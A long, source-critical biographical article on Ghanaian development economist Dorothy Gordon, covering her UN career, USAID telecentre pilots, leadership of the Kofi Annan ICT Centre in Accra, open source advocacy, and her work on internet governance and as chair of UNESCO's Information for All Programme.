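# Dorothy Gordon: a career in development, technology training and digital policy, from Ghana to UNESCO

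## Education and early work in development, to 2003

Dorothy K. Gordon is a Ghanaian development economist who has worked in international development and technology for more than thirty years. In 2003, after a career at the United Nations, she became the first head of the Ghana-India Kofi Annan Centre of Excellence in ICT (information and communication technology) in Accra. From 2018 to 2023 she chaired the Information for All Programme of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A short Creative Commons profile, *Dorothy Gordon*, also lists her as a member of an expert working group at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. She worked on the same problem, who gets to use and shape new technology, in a donor project, a national training institute and an intergovernmental programme, so readers can compare what she argued for with what happened.

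The years before 2003 are the worst documented. Most public information about them comes from short, heavily overlapping biographies of the kind that speakers and board members usually supply to their hosts. The one that World Science Forum published in 2019 matches Yidan Prize's *Dorothy K. Gordon* almost word for word. Both probably come from one original, so their agreement confirms very little. Nearly all the detail about her early jobs comes from a longer online biography, which cites no sources for it. Only one document from the period, a web page of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), independently connects her with a particular piece of work.

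### Education and first jobs

Gordon was born in Nsawam, in southern Ghana, and spent her childhood in Britain and Nigeria before returning to Ghana to attend Achimota School for her secondary education. She then studied at the University of Ghana and later at the Institute of Development Studies at the University of Sussex in England. Yidan Prize and SDG Academy's *Institution* page both describe her as a development economist by training. Neither gives the years or titles of her degrees or mentions a doctorate. Only the longer biography mentions her childhood abroad and her years at Achimota.

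Gordon did her service under Ghana's national scheme for graduates at the University of Ghana's Institute of Statistical, Social and Economic Research, where she worked on migration studies. She then moved to Senegal to join ENDA Tiers Monde, a non-governmental organisation (NGO) whose name stands for Environment and Development Action in the Third World. She began on its action research team in two regions, the Sine-Saloum and the Fleuve. In action research, researchers study a problem together with the people who have it and try out remedies as they go. Later she edited the English version of ENDA's international journal, *ENDA-Action*. Her interests at this stage were rural development and the environment, not computers.

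### Posts with the United Nations

After her postgraduate studies, Gordon joined the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which funds and runs development projects through country offices. She worked at headquarters, in a newly formed division for dealing with NGOs, as coordinator of the Africa 2000 Network. UIA's encyclopedia entry *Strengthening intergovernmental cooperation with nongovernmental organizations* describes this as a network of African NGOs that UNDP helped to create and set up a trust fund for. According to the longer biography, Gordon both designed and ran the project, which had a budget in the millions of dollars and aimed to promote sound environmental management and share technical knowledge between rural communities in different parts of Africa. The UIA entry does not name her, so it supports the network's existence but not her part in designing it.

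The second aim, villages learning from villages elsewhere on the continent, is a small-scale form of South-South cooperation (aid, training and technical exchange between developing countries). Gordon later ran an institution that India helped to found on that principle.

She then left headquarters for Zambia, where she was an Assistant Resident Representative, one of the officers under the head of UNDP's country office. Her next employer was United Nations Volunteers, which places volunteers in development projects. She was based in Geneva and Bonn, and managed its work first in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and then in South Asia.

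Gordon's most senior UN job was Senior Deputy Resident Representative in India. According to the longer biography, she oversaw one of UNDP's largest country programmes and was responsible for its targets during a reorganisation, and the office carried out its first joint programme evaluation during her time there. The evaluation's findings are not in the biography. Dr Olson, who arrived in September 2003 to lead UNDP's work in India, was also described in an eGov interview as the head of one of the agency's largest core programmes, with work on decentralisation, poverty reduction, natural resources, human development analysis and HIV/AIDS. This gives a fair idea of what a deputy there would have handled, though the article does not mention Gordon.

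Yidan Prize and SDG Academy confirm that she was posted to India, Geneva, New York and Zambia, but do not give dates. CopyrightX's *Dorothy K. Gordon* (2013) places both her UN work and her own management consultancy before her appointment in Accra, which gives an end point of 2003. The order of the India job and her consulting work in Ghana is less clear. According to the longer biography, she did some of that consulting on special leave from the UN, so she had not yet left the organisation when she turned to technology.

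Besides the USAID work described below, she consulted for UNDP, the UN Economic Commission for Africa and CAFRAD, an African training centre for public administration. As an associate of the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, she advised public bodies and civil society groups on strategy and on how to reorganise. At the Ghana Institute of Management and Public Administration, she gave lectures on how to manage an NGO. Chatham House's *Dorothy Gordon* lists management posts with the UN and "global management consulting firms on four continents", a grander description than an associateship and a firm of her own. Both accounts can be true, but without dates or employers' records it is hard to tell how much work either describes.

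### Telecentres and ICT for development

Gordon came to technology through telecentres, shared places where people who don't own a telephone or computer can use one, usually for a fee. Telecentres were then one of the main tools of ICT for development, which uses information and communication technology, such as computers, phones and the internet, to reduce poverty and improve public services.

Ghana's telephone system shows why sharing looked attractive. USAID's *Ghana Country Page*, based mostly on 1995 figures, listed 59,978 working main lines in the country, fewer than one for every hundred people. There were 28,349 customers on the waiting list and 112 faults for every 100 lines.

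*Community Learning Centers*, a concept paper by Dorsey, Hess and Fuchs for the USAID-funded LearnLink project, set out the reasoning for shared centres. People in rich countries bought computers and phones or used the ones at work. Few people in poor countries could do either, because equipment cost too much relative to incomes and because electricity and telephone networks were weak. Extending access also required people who could run the machines, but they couldn't learn to do so without access. A shared centre spread the cost of the equipment over many users and trained people on it.

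They also argued for spending public money, because the market alone would take many years to reach most rural areas and much of the urban population. Companies have good reason to ignore customers who are slow to adopt a product. A subsidised centre could create the demand first. Once enough small firms, schools, local councils and NGOs had the skills and were used to the services, they would pay for them themselves. In their view, the centre did not have to make a profit, but it did need a way to cover its costs in the long run.

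USAID put the idea into practice through the Leland Initiative, its programme to connect African countries to the internet. Breslar, Crawford and colleagues (1997) wrote in *Second Leland Information and Communication Strategic Objective Trip Report for Ghana* that its purpose was to bring Africans the benefits of the "global information revolution". USAID judged that private internet companies were already flourishing in Ghana, so it proposed to concentrate on extending full service outside Accra. A first pilot connected the University of Ghana. A second set up Community Learning Centres, and an undated USAID page lists Dorothy Gordon as the contact for these, with an email address in Ghana. The page includes project reports up to August 1998 and describes the second pilot as under way.

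That independent record of her involvement fits the longer biography, in which she is a Leland consultant on public access through telecentres, but it leaves her exact duties open. The fullest account of the centres, a chapter by Jonnie Akakpo and Mary Fontaine in *Telecentres*, the collection edited by Latchem and Walker (2001), does not mention Gordon. Akakpo and Fontaine describe a locally recruited Resident Advisor who set the centres up from 1997, a post that Akakpo held by the time the book came out. It is unknown whether Gordon held the post before him or had some other role, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame her personally for the centres' results.

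The results are still the best evidence on the approach she was working with. Three Ghanaian organisations each ran a centre. In Kumasi, a community development NGO served other development groups; in Accra, a teachers' association served schools; and in Cape Coast, a regional development commission served small businesses. Each host organisation provided the rooms, furniture, air-conditioning and telephone line. USAID supplied each centre with four to ten computers, printers and software, and paid for two salaries, an internet subscription and supplies for the first year. After that, the centres were to charge subsidised fees and work towards supporting themselves.

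Much of the early work was teaching visitors to type. Ghanaian secondary schools did not teach typing, so few visitors could use a keyboard. Each centre had a woman as manager so that women would feel welcome, and Akakpo and Fontaine reported growing numbers of women and girls, although men still outnumbered them. Recent graduates on national service, as Gordon had once been, did much of the work without charge. By 2000 the centres were almost too small to meet demand, and one had added a room to offer training and browsing for twelve hours a day.

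The centres also faced practical difficulties. The first batch of equipment was so poor that the installers wondered whether the scheme was a fraud. An energy crisis slowed business while the host organisations were trying to recover their costs. Five or more computers shared one modem on an unreliable telephone line, and the chapter describes the cost of the connection and phone time as "quite prohibitive". All three centres were on upper floors, which kept out people who could not manage the stairs. Both authors worked for LearnLink, which ran the project, so their optimism about its future should be read with caution. They published no visitor numbers or accounts, and LearnLink's involvement had ended only in June 2000, too recently for anyone to know whether the centres could survive without it.

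A sceptic could also have argued that the market was already providing shared access, and that donor subsidies might simply be paying for a competitor to private firms. Darkwa and Owen (2000), in *Role of Multipurpose Community Telecentres in Accelerating National Development in Ghana*, counted more than 1,000 small businesses across Ghana that sold telephone calls, faxes, photocopying and similar services to the public, most of them without donor help. Some non-commercial centres with donor support charged about the same for web browsing as the commercial ones did, and the Kumasi centre competed directly with private firms for part of its trade.

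Their figures point to a narrower and more defensible role for public money. In the smallest shops, which had two employees, telephone calls made up 80 per cent of sales and teaching made up none. Teaching reached 20 per cent only in larger centres. Owners stocked what walk-in customers would already pay for, and hardly any tried to sell products such as educational software for children. Darkwa and Owen therefore wanted government and donors to support services for which demand was still weak, and to let private firms take over once demand grew. This is close to what Dorsey and colleagues had argued, but it implies subsidising training, since private firms were already selling phone calls without help.

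Telecentres are meant to serve people in rural and isolated places, but the three pilots were in Ghana's capital, its second city and a regional centre on the coast. There were practical reasons to begin there, most obviously telephone lines, but the pilots could not show that the model would work in a village.

OnTheInternet reviewed larger centres that international agencies had backed in Mali, Uganda, Mozambique and South Africa, at costs of up to $250,000 each, and reported that none had yet proved able to sustain itself once outside funding stopped. *Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021) treated Ghana's later rural programme, the Community Information Centres, as a failing intervention and compared what its design assumed with the conditions it met. This was a different programme, run after Gordon's time on Leland, so the analysis does not assess her work, but it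 does suggest that the weaknesses of the first pilots were not just early difficulties.

### Broadcasting and media policy

Gordon served two terms on the board of the Ghana Broadcasting Corporation, the state-owned broadcaster. The case for public broadcasting is much the same as the case for subsidised telecentres, that information should reach people whom companies cannot profitably serve. She also belonged to the team that drafted Ghana's National Media Policy, which adopted media freedom and independence as principles. The longer biography mentions both roles without dating them, and her profiles at Yidan Prize, SDG Academy and CopyrightX omit them.

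The corporation's founding law dates from 1968, when the state controlled broadcasting. A 1993 Act made a National Media Commission responsible for media independence. The commission appoints the boards of the state-owned media, and Graphic Online's *NMC appoints new board for state-owned media* (2022) reports one round of appointments. According to MISA, a southern African press-freedom organisation, the commission's members consult the institutions they represent before they nominate anyone to the broadcaster's board. If Gordon's terms fell after 1993, the commission would have appointed her through this process, which would have made her answerable to more than the government of the day.

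The drafting work may have changed little. In its assessment of Ghana, MISA found no comprehensive broadcasting law or broadcasting policy in force, only scattered pieces of legislation. The 1968 law was still in force in 2025, when Ghana Broadcasting Corporation's *Draft Consultation Document for stakeholder comments* argued that it needed review because it predates private competition, online broadcasters and social media.

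## Running the Kofi Annan Centre in Accra, 2003 to 2016

The USAID telecentres had spent much of their time teaching visitors to type. The Kofi Annan Centre offered more advanced training, teaching graduates and working professionals to build and run networks and software. During her thirteen years there, Gordon argued that African countries need their own trained technologists, who should build on technology they can inspect and adapt.

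She gave her reasons most bluntly at a seminar on computerising Ghana's national health insurance scheme, which the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline covered in an undated report. She warned of "technology imperialism", meaning that rich countries control the development of ICT to the detriment of poorer ones, and urged Ghanaian experts to protect their own products. But she also told her audience to adopt the best international practice, and she expected neighbouring countries to turn to Ghana when they automated their own health systems.

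Chatham House describes Gordon as a strong advocate of local innovation built on open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and share under its licence. Such innovation depends on training, because permission to change code is of little use where nobody knows how to do it. Technicians who have only used closed products can operate them but not alter them.

### How the Centre began

Ghana's President John Kufuor made a state visit to India in August 2002, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on ICT. RIS's *India-Africa Partnership*, a promotional account from an Indian policy institute, dates the agreement to 2003, but 2002 is the usual date. Ghana provided the building and the administrative and technical staff. India sent computers and software, wrote the curriculum, trained the lecturers and gave US$2 million. The Indian agency in charge, the Centre for Development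 of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), continued to help with course design and staff training.

The Centre opened in December 2003. Kofi Annan, the Ghanaian who was then UN Secretary-General, called it an "especially vivid demonstration of South-South cooperation", according to UN News' *Annan welcomes new information and communications centre in Ghana* (2003). He hoped it would help close the digital divide, the gap between people who can get and use digital technology and those who cannot.

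It is unclear how the government chose Gordon as Director-General, but her UNDP post in India was an obvious qualification. Kufuor also gave the Centre a nine-member board led by the Reverend Mensah Otabil. According to GhanaWeb, the board included a former governor of the central bank, the head of a public management institute and the chairman of SOFT Tribe, a software company.

The arrangement suited her argument because India trained Ghanaian teachers rather than supplying permanent Indian ones. In a 2014 interview in Daily Post's *Bringing more women into ICT*, Gordon said that the whole faculty was Ghanaian and had trained in India, Europe and the United States.

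### Training, consulting and outreach

The best early description comes from a Global Voices blogger, signing himself andy, who toured the building in 2005. He found students huddled in small groups around laptops and workstations. The Centre's Cisco Networking Academy, which taught networking with course material from the American network equipment maker, was full of young Liberians from the Buduburam refugee camp that day. An Indian supercomputer, the most powerful computer in Ghana, was upstairs behind a door with a smart-card lock. It ran an open source operating system and was available to any Ghanaian researcher who needed it.

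C-DAC later upgraded the machine and renamed it PARAM Nkontabo. Ghana's Environmental Protection Agency and the Abdus Salam Centre for Theoretical Physics in Italy used it for research. RIS gives no number of users or publications, so it is hard to tell whether the supercomputer helped Ghanaian science much or was mainly for prestige.

By about 2015 the Centre had 40 staff, 30 per cent of them women. It taught software development and other specialist subjects, advised and trained ministries and companies, and introduced 3D printing and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Every two months it held a forum where students, clients and the public discussed new technology. Gordon said that many of the mobile applications in use in Ghana began at these forums, and RIS lists eleven products, including Nandimobile, Snoocode and Votomobile. RIS gives no founders, dates or user numbers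 for them, so Gordon's statement is the only evidence that the forums helped create them.

The Centre also ran programmes outside Accra. It held a contest in Tamale called "I can program" for secondary schools from three northern regions. MyJoyOnline reported that the Islamic Secondary School in Tamale won, and that the prizes included computers. Gordon told the students that ICT was not just for the highly educated. For the Centre's tenth anniversary, the MTN Ghana Foundation and the national students' union helped it run two-day courses for women at colleges in the same three regions. It also ran UNESCO-sponsored workshops where young people learned to build mobile applications for problems in their own districts, and were then expected to teach others.

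The Centre gave free training to girls and young women in rural communities, close to 1,000 in total according to RIS. The longer online biography of Gordon also lists code camps and information literacy lessons, and includes older people among those the Centre reached. It describes no particular course for older people and gives no figures, so the work with them is the least certain part of the outreach.

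### Open source and the vendors

Gordon argued for open technology, but not everything the Centre taught was open source, since the Liberian students studied in a Cisco academy. In a 2020 welcome for the Linux Professional Institute, a friend who had known her since 2008 wrote that the Centre "was run exclusively on Open Source technologies", which might be true of the computers in its own offices and classrooms. But he also credited her with partnerships with Google, IBM and Oracle, and in 2014 she named IBM and Ericsson among the Centre's major vendors.

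A new institute has good reasons to use a vendor's course. The material is ready, the company keeps it up to date, and employers in many countries recognise the certificate, which matters a lot to a refugee who may not stay in Ghana. Much of the knowledge also applies to other companies' equipment, because networks from different makers have to follow common technical standards to work together.

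The drawback is that a foreign company decides what students learn, and they graduate knowing its products best. That is a mild case of the dependence Gordon warned about. It would have mattered less if students also learned to work with open systems, but no public figures show how many took each kind of course. Her later position on the board of the Linux Professional Institute suggests one way to reduce that dependence. The institute certifies people who work with Linux, the open source operating system, and its certificates are not tied to any one company's products. It still listed her as a director in July 2025 and reported more than 350,000 certificate holders (Linux Professional Institute, 2025).

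The Centre also tried to change the software that governments and companies used. In April 2007 Ghana's communications minister, Mike Oquaye, said the government had asked the Centre to lead a national consultation on open source and write a first draft of a policy, according to *Ghana Pursuing Open Source Policy* (Webster, 2007). The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) later chose the Centre to host a resource centre for open source research, training and support. MyJoyOnline reported that at the resource centre's opening, the deputy communications minister, Gideon Quarcoo, said only 9 of 350 globally recognised open source initiatives were in Africa. Gordon said plenty of technology was available, but many people did not use it because they had not heard of it, could not afford it or had other reasons.

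She made the argument to small firms in February 2014, at a seminar with the Accra Chamber of Commerce and Industry. She said that companies could save on licence fees by using free programs to manage customers and staff, and that multinationals already relied on such software because it was secure and reliable. The chamber's vice-chairman, Frederick Alipui, replied that small firms would need education before they could appreciate what the programs could do, and asked for another session on practical use. Graphic Online's *Open source software can help grow SMEs* reported both speeches. Alipui's objection is strong, because a firm that saves on the licence still has to pay for installation, repairs and staff time, which may cost more than the licence would have.

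Gordon was also a long-serving council member of the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa (FOSSFA), which ran the Idlelo conferences. The 2008 conference in Dakar drew more than 400 people, according to Linux Magazine's *Making the Knowledge Economy Work for Africa*. When Idlelo came to Accra in 2010, Gordon's friend from the Linux Professional Institute had to negotiate the import duty on a shipment of free software. The software company Red Hat had posted 500 discs with a declared value of $500, and customs officials wanted $250. By the time he reached the post office, 100 discs had disappeared. He persuaded officials that the rest were worth about $20 and paid $5.

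She applied the same thinking to teaching material. At the 65th Annual New Year School, a conference in Accra, she called on universities to release course content for free and admit students without entry requirements. Students would still pay fees and sit exams to earn a degree. The University of Ghana had turned away thousands of applicants the year before for lack of space. ITWeb Africa's *Call to place Ghana academic material online* reported that she wanted the government to reward universities based on how many courses they put online and how many students signed up. The university's technology chief, Lucas Chigabatia, supported the aim but pointed to poor connections and an irregular power supply. Her proposal also had a weakness, since it would reward universities for enrolment whether or not anyone finished a course.

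This was close to the work of Creative Commons, which publishes standard open licences that let others reuse a work on stated terms. By 2020 Gordon sat on its advisory council, and the longer biography also describes her as a former board member. The same biography places her on the advisory council of kasahorow, an NGO that helps speakers of African languages use them online.

### Teaching standards and the shortage of women

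Ghana had no national standard for teaching IT, and Gordon wanted one. She told a seminar of the Association of Ghana Industries that without it, some training centres were likely to teach obsolete topics and issue certificates that fell short of international requirements. A standard would protect students, who can't easily judge a course before taking it. Gordon also had an interest in the outcome, because a standard would have helped the Centre compete with cheaper schools for students.

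At the same event she admitted that the Centre's courses were expensive, and said it was right for people to pay for proper training. MyJoyOnline's *Ghana has no IT teaching standards* gives no date for the speech. She later told RIS that the Centre subsidised some courses to keep them affordable, and RIS concluded that the Centre had opened ICT to "all citizens". Without fee lists or data on students' incomes, outsiders cannot check whether the subsidies reached people who could not otherwise have paid.

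In the 2014 interview, Gordon named the recruitment of women as the most serious challenge for Ghana's ICT institutions. She argued that every profession would come to depend on information technology, so parents should give their children, especially girls, enough exposure to understand it and build on it. Creative Commons credits her with a significant contribution to women's participation in science and technology, and the free courses for girls and the share of women on the staff give that some support. The most useful figure would be the yearly proportion of women in the Centre's main courses, but it does not seem to be public. Her 2014 remark, made after more than a decade in charge, suggests that the problem was far from solved.

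In August 2013 the website ITNewsAfrica included Gordon in a list of twenty of Africa's most powerful women in technology. Her entry, which African Leadership Magazine reprinted, lists her as president of the IPv6 Forum Ghana, which promotes the newer system of internet addresses, and chair of an e-government commission for the World IT Forum. The website published the list as a tribute for South Africa's Women's Day and did not explain how the editors chose the names. The list is evidence that she was well known in the field, but it provides little evidence of how well the Centre did its job.

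### Results and money

India's president, Pranab Mukherjee, visited the Centre on 14 June 2016 and said that it had trained over 20,000 students from Ghana and neighbouring countries. He praised Gordon's "dynamic leadership" and said that, according to the Indian High Commissioner, her commitment was at the core of the Centre's success. Mukherjee (2016), in *Speech By The President Of India, Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, also announced another million dollars for a master's programme, larger laboratories and new courses.

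He was speaking as a funder, at a ceremony, about a project that reflected well on India. His figure works out at about 1,600 people a year, which is plausible for an institute with 40 staff if many courses were short. About a year earlier, however, RIS had counted just over 10,000 students in the core courses. The larger total may include workshops and outreach, but neither source explains its method, so a student who attended a two-day workshop could count the same as one who completed a long course.

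Both figures also measure attendance, not outcomes. Mukherjee said he understood that most graduates had good positions in business and industry, and that some had founded companies. RIS names Google, Mozilla and Ushahidi, the Kenyan maker of open source mapping software, among their employers. Neither cites a survey or gives a placement rate. Judging the training would require knowing how many graduates found technical work and how they compared with similar people who had not attended, but no independent evaluation of that kind appears to be public. The Centre is not unusual in lacking one, and the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, has called some of the writing on India's training programmes for other countries celebratory.

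Around 2015 the Centre still drew on a government grant as well as its own earnings, and its managers said they planned to make it self-supporting. They rented out the auditorium to raise money and hoped to sell more consulting. The Linux Professional Institute's welcome therefore also needs some correction where it says that Gordon took the Centre from total dependence on government money to financial sustainability.

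A later audit by the Auditor-General found that in 2017 the Centre paid 400,000 cedis of its own income into the state's main account and kept 2,094,002 cedis, or 84 per cent, which it spent without Parliament's approval. MyJoyOnline reported that this broke the financial regulations. Gordon had left the year before, so the breach can't be held against her. But the Centre earned about 2.5 million cedis in its first full year without her, which makes the claim that its income grew under her more believable.

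### Her departure and the Centre since

Gordon left in December 2016. On 2 December she wrote to a Creative Commons mailing list that her work address would close "in a few days as I end my term" (Gordon, 2016, *IMPORTANT*). She gave no reason, but her wording suggests the ordinary end of an appointment.

Kwasi Adu-Gyan followed her as Director-General, though the date of his appointment is uncertain. He was in charge when India handed over the million dollars, more than two years after Mukherjee's promise, at a ceremony for the 150th anniversary of Gandhi's birth. The two sides had still not agreed the terms for releasing the money. Graphic Online's *Kofi Annan Centre receives $1 million grant from India* mentions research and training as the grant's purposes, but not the master's programme. At the ceremony, Adu-Gyan asked for the Centre to become autonomous so that it could raise revenue.

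Under him the Centre developed its own operating system, Nyansapo, going further with open source than its public record shows for Gordon's time. In September 2019 he said that adopting it would save the government an estimated $20 million a year, according to GhanaWeb's *Adopt open-source software to save US$20m annually* (2019), but the report gives no calculation. The Centre also worked with Indian developers on free software for schools, many of which could not afford commercial programs or used pirated copies. MyJoyOnline reported that the model was an operating system India had already developed for its own schools. Gordon had argued for a similar approach, in which Ghanaian programmers would adapt another country's work to local needs.

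UNICEF's *Ghana* (2022) records that the Centre's educational operating system, EduNOSS, became the first Ghanaian product on an international register of digital public goods, a category that includes open source software for development. UNICEF also found that start-ups did not understand open source licences or how to make a living from the software, and that the government's IT staff still needed a good deal of training in it, fifteen years after the Centre was given the job of drafting a national policy. More recently, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open source code, joined UNDP in Ghana for talks on how the government could adopt open source on a large scale.

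The Centre is now known as GI-KACE, and its Director-General is Collins Yeboah-Afari. His *Welcome Address* for its twentieth anniversary says the Centre has trained over 50,000 people in its regular diploma and certificate programmes. If that count is comparable with Mukherjee's, the Centre trained some 30,000 people in the seven years after Gordon left, more than twice the earlier rate, but it may instead have changed how it counts.

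The Centre's ties to government remain close. The communications minister inaugurated a new board in July 2025, and GI-KACE listed three MPs among its nine members, including the chair. The Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations has since introduced another MP as the Centre's deputy head. The ministry is also preparing a larger national programme of digital skills training. In 2026 the Centre marked Girls in ICT Day with the Ghana Education Service, and Yeboah-Afari called on Africans to build their own systems for storing and processing data.

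## Internet governance and the UNESCO chairmanship

Gordon took up international policy work while she was still running the Centre. In 2014 she joined a commission that set out principles for governing the internet, and in 2018 she became Chair of the council of UNESCO's Information for All Programme (IFAP), which helps governments widen access to information and knowledge. She treated access to information as a public duty. She also wanted international bodies to bring about change inside countries, which was hard for the commission and IFAP because neither could compel governments to act.

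### The Global Commission on Internet Governance

Two think tanks, CIGI in Canada and Chatham House in London, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance in January 2014 because they feared the internet was fragmenting. Internet governance covers the technical standards, laws and shared rules that shape how the network runs and how people use it. Governments make some of these, and engineers, companies and campaigners help make others. CIGI and Chatham House (2014) listed Gordon among the first members and promised a policy framework that would make this arrangement more legitimate without slowing innovation.

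Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the group of 29. Four members came from African countries. Gordon and Nii Quaynor, who had set up some of the continent's first internet connections, were the two from Ghana. Other members included a former head of the British electronic intelligence agency GCHQ, a former US secretary of homeland security and the head of an international network that campaigns for affordable access.

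The Global Commission on Internet Governance issued its first big statement, *Toward a Social Compact for Digital Privacy and Security* (2015), at a conference on cyberspace in The Hague that April. It called for an understanding between citizens, governments, companies and engineers about who may do what with people's data. Under this compact, police and intelligence agencies should collect data only for purposes set out in law beforehand, and only as far as necessary and proportionate. Governments should not make companies build "back doors", which are hidden ways around a product's security. Companies should tell users how they use their data commercially, give them some choice about it, and offer redress after a breach. In a survey of 23,326 internet users in 24 countries, 74 per cent were concerned about companies monitoring them and selling their data, and 61 per cent about surveillance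 by their own government.

Nobody has to keep a social compact. The Commission called spying for political advantage illegitimate, but its objection gives governments that do it little reason to stop. The Commission partly accepted this. It did not expect a universal compact at first, but hoped that good national practice would spread and eventually become customary international law, which it thought was many years away. It defended this slow route by arguing that attitudes can sometimes change faster than states can negotiate treaties.

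The Global Commission on Internet Governance announced the statement to the press in *Digital privacy and trust through new global social compact* (2015), which someone forwarded to an African internet mailing list. The sender complained that technical people avoided these issues and that everyone else was scared of the technology, and wanted more Africans to join the debate.

The Global Commission on Internet Governance released its final report, *One Internet* (2016), on 21 June 2016 at a ministerial meeting in Cancún, Mexico, according to the University of Southampton's *The future of the Internet is at risk say global web experts* (2016). In it, the commission argued for a network that is open, secure, trustworthy and inclusive. Every member supported the report as a whole, though not every detail, so Gordon can be said to have endorsed its general direction, but not necessarily every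 view in it.

Its chapter on access is the closest to her own work. At the end of 2015 only 43 per cent of the world's people were online, and in some of the poorest countries only one in ten. Women had 84 per cent as much access to the internet and mobile phones as men. Mobile internet in developing countries could cost between 8.9 and 11.5 per cent of average income. The Commission wanted governments to bring prices down through competition first, and to spend public money where private investors would not. It recommended public access points in schools and libraries, and laying fibre-optic cable alongside new roads and power lines to save money. USAID's contractors had used much the same reasoning for Ghana's telecentres in the 1990s.

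The Commission was more divided on zero-rating, where a phone company lets customers use certain services, such as Facebook or Wikipedia, without paying for the data. People who cannot afford a full connection may get useful information about health or schooling this way, and may later decide to pay for more. But the company usually chooses the services, new competitors find it harder to reach these customers, and the schemes treat users as consumers of content rather than potential creators. The Commission asked regulators to make sure that zero-rating did not distort competition, but did not ask governments to ban it. The concern about treating users only as consumers is similar to Gordon's complaint about "technology imperialism", but the Commission wrote as a group, so there is no way to tell which members pressed the point.

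It is hard to find a law or policy that either document changed. Specialists did discuss them at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2016, in a session covered by Digital Watch's *A new social compact for internet governance* (2016), but two of the main speakers had worked on the Commission.

### How IFAP works

UNESCO created IFAP in 2001 by merging its General Information Programme, which dealt largely with libraries, archives and documentation, with a programme on computing. IFAP was meant to narrow the gap between the information rich and the information poor. It settled on five priorities: information for development, information literacy (being able to find and judge information), preservation, ethics and accessibility. The International Publishers Association lists a sixth in the current plan, multilingualism in cyberspace.

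UNESCO's General Conference elects the member states on the IFAP Council, which had 22 members in 2020. The Council then elects a Bureau, headed by the Chair, with one officer from each of UNESCO's six regional groups. UNESCO employees run the programme from day to day. Countries can also set up national IFAP committees to turn the programme's aims into domestic policy. Ghana's national committee is separate from the Council that Gordon chaired.

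IFAP can publish guidance, hold conferences and help a ministry draft a policy, but it cannot require a government to adopt one. The full Council meets rarely. IFACCA's *UNESCO IFAP set to deliberate on challenges in building inclusive knowledge societies* (2020) announced the Council's eleventh session for September 2020. The twelfth followed in June 2023, according to UNECA's *12th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme* (2023). UNESCO held another in April 2025, and the next is scheduled for May 2027, according to the timetable for UNESCO's *14th session of the Intergovernmental Council for the Information for All Programme*.

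IFAP has been short of money from the start. In *The IFLA-UNESCO partnership 1947-2012*, a history written from the point of view of libraries, Lor (2012) called the programme "woefully under-resourced" for the size of its task. He described a 2007 external evaluation by Gurstein and Taylor, which found that IFAP had achieved little in its first six years. The evaluators were particularly troubled that it had been almost invisible at the UN's two summits on the information society, where it should have had a lot to contribute. They blamed an unclear mandate and cumbersome governance as well as the shortage of money and staff.

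A draft plan produced in response proposed abolishing the Council and moving its work into UNESCO's regular programme and budget. The reasoning was that if access to information is one of UNESCO's basic duties, it should not need a separate structure. Gordon's position rests on the same premise, but the plan would have eliminated the body she later led. The Council rejected the proposal. A separate council gives governments a place to discuss information policy, which a budget line would not, but the members were also voting on whether their own body would continue.

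Lor thought that IFAP became noticeably more active after 2008, when it prepared a template for national information policies and set up an online observatory. But in 2012 UNESCO's Director-General still said that IFAP had too few staff and too little money, and asked member states for larger voluntary contributions. Lor's history ends there, six years before Gordon became Chair, so it gives background on the organisation she took on but doesn't show how well funded it was in her time.

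### The ROAM principles

UNESCO's standard for the internet, the ROAM principles, is that it should respect human Rights, be Open and Accessible to all, and have Multiple stakeholders in its governance. The Yidan Prize calls Gordon a strong advocate of these principles and links her advocacy to her work with the open movement and Creative Commons.

The openness principle is closest to her case for open source software in Accra. Open technical standards let anyone build a new service without asking permission. Accessibility depends on price, language, skill and disability as well as cables, which is why it fits with training. The principles also depend on one another. A cheap connection is of limited use to a journalist if the government reads her messages, and people who cannot afford to go online get little benefit from a right to information.

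Governments disagree most about the fourth principle. At a world telecommunications conference in 2012, some wanted states to have a larger role in running the internet, while many others defended the arrangement in which companies, engineers and civil society also take part. Poor countries have a reasonable complaint about that arrangement, because they can't afford to send people to every meeting as large companies and rich states can. In a UN body they at least have a vote. Defenders of the arrangement usually answer that governments are often the censors, so they shouldn't make the decisions alone.

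IFAP is an awkward place to promote the principle because only states sit on its Council. Outside organisations such as IFLA, the international library federation, attend as observers.

### Her years as Chair

SDG Academy's *UNESCO Information for All Programme* dates Gordon's chairmanship from 2018 to 2023. The starting year comes from that biography, but World Science Forum's *Ms Dorothy Gordon* confirms that she was chair in 2019.

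As Chair she attended the 49th annual conference of IASA, the international association of sound and audiovisual archives. In *UNESCO IFAP Attends IASA at IAS*, Seay quoted her warning that environmental damage and changes in technology threatened cultural and language material that researchers had collected in the early twentieth century. Even a well-preserved recording is unusable if nobody has a machine that plays it. She said IFAP and IASA would work together on the problem.

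The Council re-elected her on 2 March 2020 at an extraordinary session in Paris. India Education Diary's *Pledging support to those most in need*, which appears to reproduce UNESCO's announcement, reported that the vote was unanimous. This is weak evidence of her personal support, because the Council had customarily acted by consensus since its foundation, according to the same article. UNESCO had just reduced the Bureau from eight members to six. Belgium, Jamaica, Malaysia and Russia supplied the vice-chairs, and Oman the rapporteur.

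She stated her position most clearly in her speech that day. "We must focus at the country level", she said, and improve policies that make a difference for the people who really need IFAP's support. Moez Chakchouk, who had served with her on the Global Commission and was by then UNESCO's assistant director-general for communication and information, called IFAP an "intergovernmental fast-track to achieve policy consensus". That description was generous, since the council held only two ordinary sessions in the next four years.

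The pandemic then pushed much of the work online. In August 2020 partners in India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa held a three-day online conference on global divides under IFAP's auspices. In the conference report, UNESCO IFAP (2020) thanks Gordon and Evgeny Kuzmin, who co-chaired IFAP's work on multilingualism, for inspiring the event. Few other documents from her term credit her personally. In September the Council met online and began work on a new strategic plan.

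In July 2022 IFAP and IFLA launched a new version of the Public Library Manifesto in Dublin, according to the GCED Clearinghouse. The manifesto sets out what public libraries are for, and it fits Gordon's view of access as a public duty. But it is much older than her chairmanship. IFLA drafted the 1994 version and sent it to UNESCO for endorsement.

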